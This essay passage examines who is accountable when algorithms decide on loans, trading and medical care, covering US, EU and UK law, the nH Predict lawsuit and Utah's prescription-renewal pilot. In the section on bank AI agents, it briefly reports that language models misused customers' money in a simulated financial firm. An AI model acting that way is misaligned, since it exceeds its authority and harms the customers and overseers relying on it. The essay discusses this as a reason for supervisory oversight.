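The SEC concentrated on the missing second check rather than on the technician, who would have been easy to blame. It didn't penalise the chief executive either, although his yearly certificate was defective. He was supposed to certify that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed. As a result, no senior person had to answer for years of neglect. Knight had had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake.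 It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send out faulty orders.

The order also did not compensate other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got a better price as a result and others got a worse one, but the $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury.

In January 2025 the SEC imposed $90 million in penalties on Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager. Employees had known since at least 2019 that staff could change the firm's investment models without approval, but the firm did not deal with the weakness until 2023. In the meantime, one employee's unauthorised changes cost some clients' funds about $165 million, which the firm repaid.

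### The reasons an American bank must give

Knight's failure was obvious within minutes, whereas a borrower may never find out that a program treated her badly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 therefore gives applicants a right to know why a lender refused them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough.

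The shopkeeper's notice might list her overdrafts and irregular sales. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the bank to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She might not learn that she would have got the loan without the overdrafts, or how the bank chose its cutoff.

Even choosing the main reasons takes judgement, because the commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. The table compares the shopkeeper's score with invented averages for other applicants.

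| | Overdrafts | Irregular sales |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to her risk | 6 | 3 |
| Average for people who only just qualified | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 5 | 0.5 |
| Her gap from those who only just qualified | 5 | 0.5 |
| Her gap from all applicants | 1 | 2.5 |

The main reason is the overdrafts under the first comparison and the irregular sales under the second. The notice can list both because there are only two factors. But a model may use hundreds of inputs, and according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so the bank's choice of comparison can determine which reasons she learns.

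In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on a sample form if that item wasn't the real reason. Circulars only set out how the agency reads the law, and the CFPB has withdrawn dozens of guidance documents since 2025. The duty to give reasons is safer because it is in the regulation, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) doesn't list it among the main changes to Regulation B.

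If a lender breaks these rules, an applicant can sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Proving a loss is difficult if the lender had good grounds for refusing her and only the notice broke the rules.

### Unequal effects without intent

The 2026 changes affect a different part of the Act, which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and certain other characteristics. For nearly fifty years, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", usually called disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a policy that was neutral on its face but hurt one group much more than another, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

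In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test from the regulation and said that the Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability. The change took effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

Supporters of the change argue that the Act forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and never mentions effects. They also think the disparate impact test encourages lenders to watch their racial statistics instead of judging each applicant individually. Critics point to Congress's stated intentions. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the new reading as contrary to fifty years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. It also traces the change to an April 2025 executive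 order that directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view of what a statute means.

The effects test mattered for accountability because it came closer than any other part of American credit law to requiring lenders to justify their decisions. A notice of refusal tells one applicant which factors lowered her score. Under the effects test, a lender might have to defend using those factors at all and show that it had looked for a fairer alternative. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would do little about a lending model with the same fault as the care algorithm that ranked Black patients too low.

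Other laws still cover some cases, so a borrower's protection now depends more on what the loan is for and where she lives. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, which helps people who apply for mortgages, and some states have their own rules. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company hadn't tested its models for such effects.

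### Scores and explanations in the European Union

European law relies mainly on rights over personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. A company can still make such a decision in some circumstances, for example if it is necessary for a contract. The person affected can then usually give their view, contest the decision and insist that a human reconsider it.

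A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general description, claiming that the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose their protection, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and the agency that did know had no duty to explain it. The ruling closed a gap that had left neither company answerable.

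The ruling doesn't settle how much a decision must depend on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank could claim that its officers consider every score alongside other evidence. If each officer has to approve 200 refusals a day, that claim is hard to believe, but a court needs evidence about the officers' work to reject it.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an applicant is entitled to learn about an automated credit check. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after a check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually used to get a result from her data. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result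 might be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer can see.

This gives the shopkeeper more than the American notice does, if the data are about her personally and not about a company she has set up. The lender could tell her that it refused the loan because of the overdrafts, and she would then know what to challenge. But several changes might reverse a refusal, and the lender can choose which to mention. Knowing what would have changed the result also does not show that the lender's rule is reasonable.

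Authorities have begun to enforce these rights. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company about €492,000. The company had used automated decisions to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit, and hadn't properly explained the refusals when they asked. People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The developer must manage foreseeable risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep records and allow human oversight. Before using the system, the lender must assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. The lender must also monitor the system and assign competent staff to oversee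 it, with authority to intervene. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act does not entitle a refused applicant to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

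### Challenging a model from inside the bank

A single customer can't see that a bank's model has underestimated a whole group of applicants. Someone with access to all the results has to look for that, and US bank supervisors have long expected banks to do it themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, which was the standard reference on the subject for fifteen years. The agencies expected banks to test their models before use, keep checking them, and have them critically reviewed by people who hadn't built them.

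The agencies replaced it in April 2026 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model and get it changed if necessary. They need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank for others to listen. These experts form a small forum inside the bank that can ask the developers to justify their assumptions.

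However, the new guidance is weaker in several ways. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, including the language-model agents that banks are now adopting. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds older documents, including 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

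SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The 2026 version refers to "adverse financial consequences". Both were written mainly to protect banks, but the newer definition makes it even easier to overlook a borrower. If the shopkeeper's bank refuses too many people who would have repaid, the bank loses some profit and her shop may close, but only the bank's loss clearly counts as model risk.

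A bank that buys its model from another company may not receive the code or the data. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still find out how the model works and check its results. That keeps the responsibility with the bank, but a small lender may have little power to make a large supplier answer its questions.

### A named manager in the United Kingdom

After the financial crisis of 2008, British politicians were frustrated that so few senior bankers had been held accountable. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, requires a bank to write down what each top manager is responsible for. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

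Regulators have already used the regime to penalize a manager over a computer failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and it paid £32.7 million in redress. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the project. At Knight, by comparison, the SEC didn't penalize the only person formally required to certify the controls.

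What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when nobody fully understands the model. No honest manager could accept responsibility for a large neural network if she had to know how it reaches each decision, but her responsibility would mean very little if she only had to read the supplier's brochure. A sensible standard would probably cover what she can control, such as what the system may do, how staff test it and when they must switch it off.

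In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for clearer rules. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, had told the committee that managers should show they understood and controlled the risks in their areas. He saw no need for a new post responsible for AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee criticised a "wait and see" approach and urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much managers need to understand.

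Fining a manager doesn't compensate the customer, but in the UK an individual or small business can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The service can order compensation, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. However, it only considers complaints that people bring, and a borrower who doesn't suspect that a program assessed her incorrectly is unlikely to bring one.

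### Agents that can act for a bank

Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators are questioning banks about AI agents, which can do more than produce a score. The regulators want to know what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions, whether people remain involved in important ones and how a bank would shut an agent down. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the American agencies declined to comment.

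In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners should judge a system mainly by what could go wrong, how independently it acts and how well people oversee it. A simple agent that can move customers' money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

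For systems that could do serious harm, examiners may ask whether the staff in charge have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The question is useful because a loan officer with two minutes per refusal has the authority to intervene but not the ability. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct an agent's important actions, and procedures for suspending the agent and reversing the harm. Knight had no clear procedure for suspending its program. Some of an agent's mistakes are also harder to reverse than a wrong fee. For example, a bank can't take back a letter that has told a husband about his wife's divorce lawyer.

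Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the AI uses that may get closer attention. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Language models misused customers' money in the simulated financial firm, which suggests that the examiners' questions are worth asking. Older laws still determine whether a bank has to act on the answers.

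### When every lender refuses

These arrangements provide very different parts of accountability.

| Arrangement | Explanation | Justification | Sanction | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (US) | To the regulator | The firm must have reasonable controls | Fines, censure | Not in Knight's case |
| Reasons for refusal (US) | Main factors, to the applicant | No | Through regulators and courts | For losses the applicant can prove |
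| GDPR (EU) | How her data led to the result | A person must hear her challenge | Fines | For damage from a breach |
| AI Act, from December 2027 (EU) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Partly, through checks before use | Fines | No |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | Inside the bank | To the bank's own experts | Not for ignoring the guidance alone | No |
| Senior managers (UK) | To the regulator | The manager's reasonable steps | Fines and bans for individuals | Separately, through the ombudsman |

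Nearly all of these rules apply to one firm at a time. Suppose five banks use the same scoring model and all refuse a shopkeeper a loan. Each bank can give her accurate reasons, have its own experts test the model and name a careful manager responsible for it, so she can be left without a loan even though nobody has broken a rule. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but this advice covers only the models within a single bank.

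The Treasury Committee's most promising idea for this problem is for the Bank of England and the FCA to stress-test firms against market shocks caused by automated systems, such as many trading programs selling at once. Regulators could adapt this method to lending by sending the same invented applications to all five banks and counting how many every bank rejects.

Such a test would show how many people a shared model excludes, but a regulator would still have to decide who should act. The obvious candidate is the company that sells the model, because only it deals with all five banks. Under the American guidance, each bank has to check what it buys, and the seller has no duty to the shopkeeper. The EU goes further, placing duties directly on credit agencies and developers. Even there, a seller that explains each score properly and tests its system for bias may have no clear duty to ask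 how many lenders rely on it.

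## Who answers for algorithms in medicine

A bank's customer deals mostly with a company, but a patient usually also has a doctor, who owes him a personal duty of care and can lose her licence for neglecting it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that when software advises her, she often lacks the control and knowledge that would make it fair to hold her accountable for the result, even though she may seem the obvious person to answer for it. They argue that nobody else clearly has that control and knowledge either.

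### A program that advises on sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if the patient's blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. They still disagree about the right balance between the two. Researchers at Imperial College London built a program, the AI Clinician, to recommend one. It reads 48 items from the patient's record and suggests a dose range for each treatment every four hours. The researchers trained it on the records of thousands of earlier patients, rewarding it for avoiding deaths. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the researchers had tested it only on past patients' records.

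Habli and colleagues apply the usual conditions of control and knowledge, but they don't excuse anyone who lacks either through recklessness or negligence. A doctor who follows the AI Clinician makes the final decision and meets both conditions for it. But she can't change how the program interprets the patient's data or see how it reached its recommendation.

The program may also miss things she would notice. The record doesn't show all the fluid a patient gains and loses, so the program might recommend more for someone who is visibly swollen with it. She might dismiss a single bizarre blood result as a laboratory error, while the program treats it as accurate. And because the program uses only the patient's present state, it could recommend a sudden change of dose that doctors would normally avoid.

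The developers know more about the program but less about the ward. They can't specify in advance everything that good sepsis treatment involves, because doctors treat sepsis differently and the best treatment changes as new drugs and infections appear. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being accountable for the program's decisions. They want developers and safety engineers to share the accountability, and the evidence of safety to be updated for as long as a hospital uses the program.

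Their argument gives too much weight to the doctor's ignorance of how the program works. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands if trials have shown whom it helps and how often it does harm. A trial could provide the same evidence about following the AI Clinician's recommendations. The lack of such a trial is a better reason to doubt that the doctor knows enough, but a hospital that used an untested program on patients could hardly claim its ignorance was unavoidable.

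Their other main point is harder to answer. If the doctor works out her own view each time, the program adds little, and if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and knowledge. Suppose the program makes 72 recommendations a day for her twelve patients. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take twelve hours. If one in six differs sharply from the current treatment, checking only those would take two hours. That seems a sensible compromise, although it misses patients for whom the program and the current treatment are wrong in the same way.

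Habli and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean moral responsibility, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether the hospital has to explain a death or pay compensation for it.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the software

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might decide. Michael Bernstein and colleagues recruited more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

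The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing about AI. The other four read that an AI system had also examined the scan and had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some of these participants also learned the system's error rates. The university gives these results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
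|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. Some of the difference between rows is reasonable, because a radiologist who overrules a warning had a reason to look again. But jurors hear only about a warning that turned out to be right. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show bleeding, and it flags 18 of those 20 along with 36 healthy scans. Two out of three flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right. If she confirmed all 54 because she was afraid of being sued, 36 people would face further tests or treatment they didn't need.

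Bernstein suspects that jurors think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling them about its error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, which supports his explanation. A defence lawyer could also tell jurors about error rates at a real trial.

A later experiment by the team suggests that hospitals can also protect radiologists by changing how they work. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty to the patient when she looked at the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when she looked both before and after it. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants were crediting her care, not the result. A second look can be real care, but in a busy department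 it could also become a formality that takes a few seconds.

These were short written cases, without lawyers, witnesses or jury discussion, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. In some countries, court-appointed experts rather than jurors decide whether there was negligence. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knew whether the American pattern held there, and they tested this in a randomised trial across countries.

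*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" that American doctors already face, because the law can blame them for following harmful advice from AI and for ignoring helpful advice. The brain-bleed figures suggest that the two risks aren't equal. Half the jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake, and three-quarters did when the AI had been right. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid losing a lawsuit should therefore agree with the software, even though hospitals rely on her to catch its mistakes.

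### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Software can also affect whether an insurer pays for care that a doctor has recommended. The best-known American case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

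His estate and other patients sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in November 2023. They want to represent everyone the same practice affected. Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that the insurer used the program in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege that patients who won an appeal soon received a new denial, and that the insurer paid the few claims that got far enough to produce a final ruling.

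The insurer denies that the program decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who review the patient's own records against Medicare's criteria. The company says that these doctors don't rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use it to plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs to stay.

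Even if all of that is true, the program could affect denials by influencing the review dates. In a hypothetical case, a patient needs 24 days of care, each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending it, and a doctor signs every denial. If his coordinator reviews him once, on day 22, his risk of a wrongful denial is 10%. If a low estimate from the program leads her to review him on days 16, 19 and 22, his risk is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%.

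The most quoted figure in the lawsuit is that patients who appealed their denials got more than 90% of them reversed. This figure covers only appealed denials, so it can't be the overall error rate, as some people have described it. According to the newsletter, the complaint claims that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, from which we can infer very little about the other 9,980 decisions. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, or the sickest may have been too ill to try. The figures do show that appeals are a poor safeguard when hardly anyone uses them.

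In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled on the insurer's request to dismiss the case. Patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal before going to court, and none of these patients had. He excused them because, if their allegations were true, the insurer had made the appeal almost impossible to finish. But he also held that federal Medicare law overrides most of their claims, which relied on state law. He let two of the seven claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. The question is whether the insurer kept the promise in its policy documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care.

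The insurer then tried to limit which documents it had to hand over. In *Order* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required it to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. She also required the relevant records of its internal AI review board, and documents about how it assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. She didn't require the program's source code, data or rules, because they weren't relevant to the contract claims. That seems right for this lawsuit, because an auditor could learn from the code how the program predicts a 16-day stay, but not what happens to an employee who ignores the prediction.

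The patients' main theory of damages is equally narrow. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) says that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the decisions by doctors that they had paid for. The insurer wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents customers from challenging regulator-approved prices in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the court allowed the insurer on 1 September to add that defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts.

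No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care, or whether the patients can sue as a group. But the lawsuit has already forced the insurer to explain its conduct to people outside the company, which is a large part of accountability. The lawsuit probably won't settle whether Lokken needed more than 19 days of rehabilitation, because the remaining claims depend on who made the decision, not whether it was medically right.

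### Whether a doctor's signature is enough

Some states now write a similar promise into law. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Software can help, but it must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about a group. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent medical judgement.

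These laws let software approve care without a doctor, which makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can injure the patient. But they have a large gap, because the federal law that defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth probably prevents states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage. The federal agency that runs Medicare has its own rule, and told insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's coverage.

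A doctor's signature, like that of the loan officer who approves 200 refusals a day, doesn't show that the signer thought about the case. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients have sued the insurer Cigna, alleging that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If the allegation is true, a doctor could sign these denials without making a medical judgement on any of them.

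The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. For stays predicted to last 20 days, this would leave an average margin of less than five hours. Even an employee with plenty of time to think about a patient might follow the prediction to protect her job.

A regulator could test whether doctors exercise real judgement by slipping 100 files with clearly wrong software recommendations into their work, much as airports test baggage screeners. If the doctors corrected 90 of them, their review would be worth having. If they corrected only five, their signatures would mainly give the insurer somebody to blame. A test like this would make the California and Texas laws much stronger, because a patient can't find out how long a doctor spent on her file.

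### Insurance in place of a doctor

Utah is testing the opposite approach. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a startup whose software renews prescriptions without waiting for a doctor's approval. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes addictive painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. A patient pays $4 and answers questions about their health. The software checks their prescription history, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers them to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew that class on its own.

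Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other specialists in 2025 and found that healthcare AI systems marketed as autonomous were working under almost complete human oversight. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" meant, which the researchers think makes it easier for developers, hospitals and regulators to leave responsibility to each other. In Utah's pilot, it is at least clear which decision the software makes.

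The head of the American Medical Association warned that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks to patients. The consumer group Public Citizen also objected to software refilling prescriptions by itself. The man with diabetes and a weak heart is an example of why they worry. Some heart tablets can harm the kidneys, so his doctor may use a renewal to order a blood test, and she may notice that his ankles are swollen. The software can ask about his ankles, but it depends on his answer. But a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets, which is also dangerous.

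At the launch, the company said its software's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot covers only renewals, so those cases aren't results from it, and matching a doctor's plan doesn't show what happened to the patient afterwards. Few researchers track patient outcomes. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a review in which only 5% of evaluations of agentic AI examined how systems behaved over time.

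The first 250 renewals can't settle the question either. Even if doctors find no serious errors in them, the true error rate could still be around 1%, which would mean about 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. If the true rate were 1.2%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no serious errors in 250 renewals (0.988<sup>250</sup>).

Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance for the software, as a doctor would. An insurer that expects many claims will charge more or ask for better safeguards, which gives the company some reason to be careful. For example, if a successful claim costs $300,000 on average, an insurer that received the whole $4 from each renewal would break even at one successful claim per 75,000 renewals. However, the premium depends on claims, so it doesn't account for injuries that never lead to one. If only one in ten injured patients wins a claim, the same insurer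 would break even at one injury per 7,500 renewals.

A malpractice policy can pay for harm, but it can't replace an accountable practitioner. It normally pays only when the insured is legally at fault, and while courts have long worked out what a careful doctor would do, they have hardly begun to do the same for software. The insurer also doesn't have to explain the renewal to the patient. If a doctor keeps renewing a dangerous prescription, her licensing board can question her and stop her from practising. In Utah, the state can question the company and end the pilot, but then the company is answering for the software.

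### Defective software in the European Union

The new European Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to get compensation from manufacturers. It explicitly includes software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As usual in product liability, a patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

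Suppose a hospital buys a commercial sepsis program that recommends too much fluid, and the fluid damages a patient's lungs. The patient would find it hard to prove a defect in a large trained model. If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

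Under the directive, if a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability for a defect by pointing out that a human made the final decision. It also remains liable for defects that arise later from its own updates, or from the way the program continues to learn under its control.

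The directive does not apply to programs already on the market before the deadline unless someone substantially changes them. Those programs stay under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive also exempts free open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it could help the patient with damaged lungs. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as that of the shopkeeper whose bank refused her a loan.

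The AI Act is meant to prevent such harm, but its duties for medical devices don't start until 2 August 2028, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them from August 2027. They apply to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. This includes most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The duties for systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, or that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to healthcare, start earlier, on 2 December 2027. In the meantime, Europe's existing rules on medical devices continue to apply, and breaking a mandatory safety rule is another ground for presuming a defect.

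The Act treats patients worse than borrowers in one respect. Its right to an explanation covers decisions about credit and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose doctor followed a sepsis program therefore has to rely on other laws or the doctor's willingness to tell him.

### A patient whom nobody refused

| Arrangement | Part of accountability it secures | What it leaves out |
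|---|---|---|
| Malpractice law (US) | Justification by the doctor, and compensation if she was negligent | Often the developer, and harm without negligence |
| Contract claims over nH Predict (US) | Explanation of how the insurer made decisions, and possibly compensation | Whether the denials were medically right |
| Clinician-decision laws (US states) | A named professional whom a regulator can question | Proof that she used her judgement |
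| Utah's pilot | Compensation if the software's owner is liable, and a state that can end the pilot | A practitioner who can give the patient reasons |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Compensation without proof of fault, and disclosure of evidence | Punishment, and purely financial loss |
| AI Act for medical devices (EU), from August 2028 | Checks and records that regulators can inspect, and fines | Compensation, and a right to an explanation |

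Most of these arrangements would do nothing for the man with diabetes and a weak heart, who got no calls from the nurse because a program ranked him just below the cut-off. He never asked for the calls, so no insurer denied them and no doctor had to sign a refusal. His own doctor didn't overrule a warning either. To make any claim, he would first have to find out that the clinic had ranked him. In Europe he could then argue that a ranking that leaves out very sick people is defective. The manufacturer might reply that its program predicted costs accurately, as the care-management score did, and a court would have to decide whether patients are entitled to expect a ranking by need.
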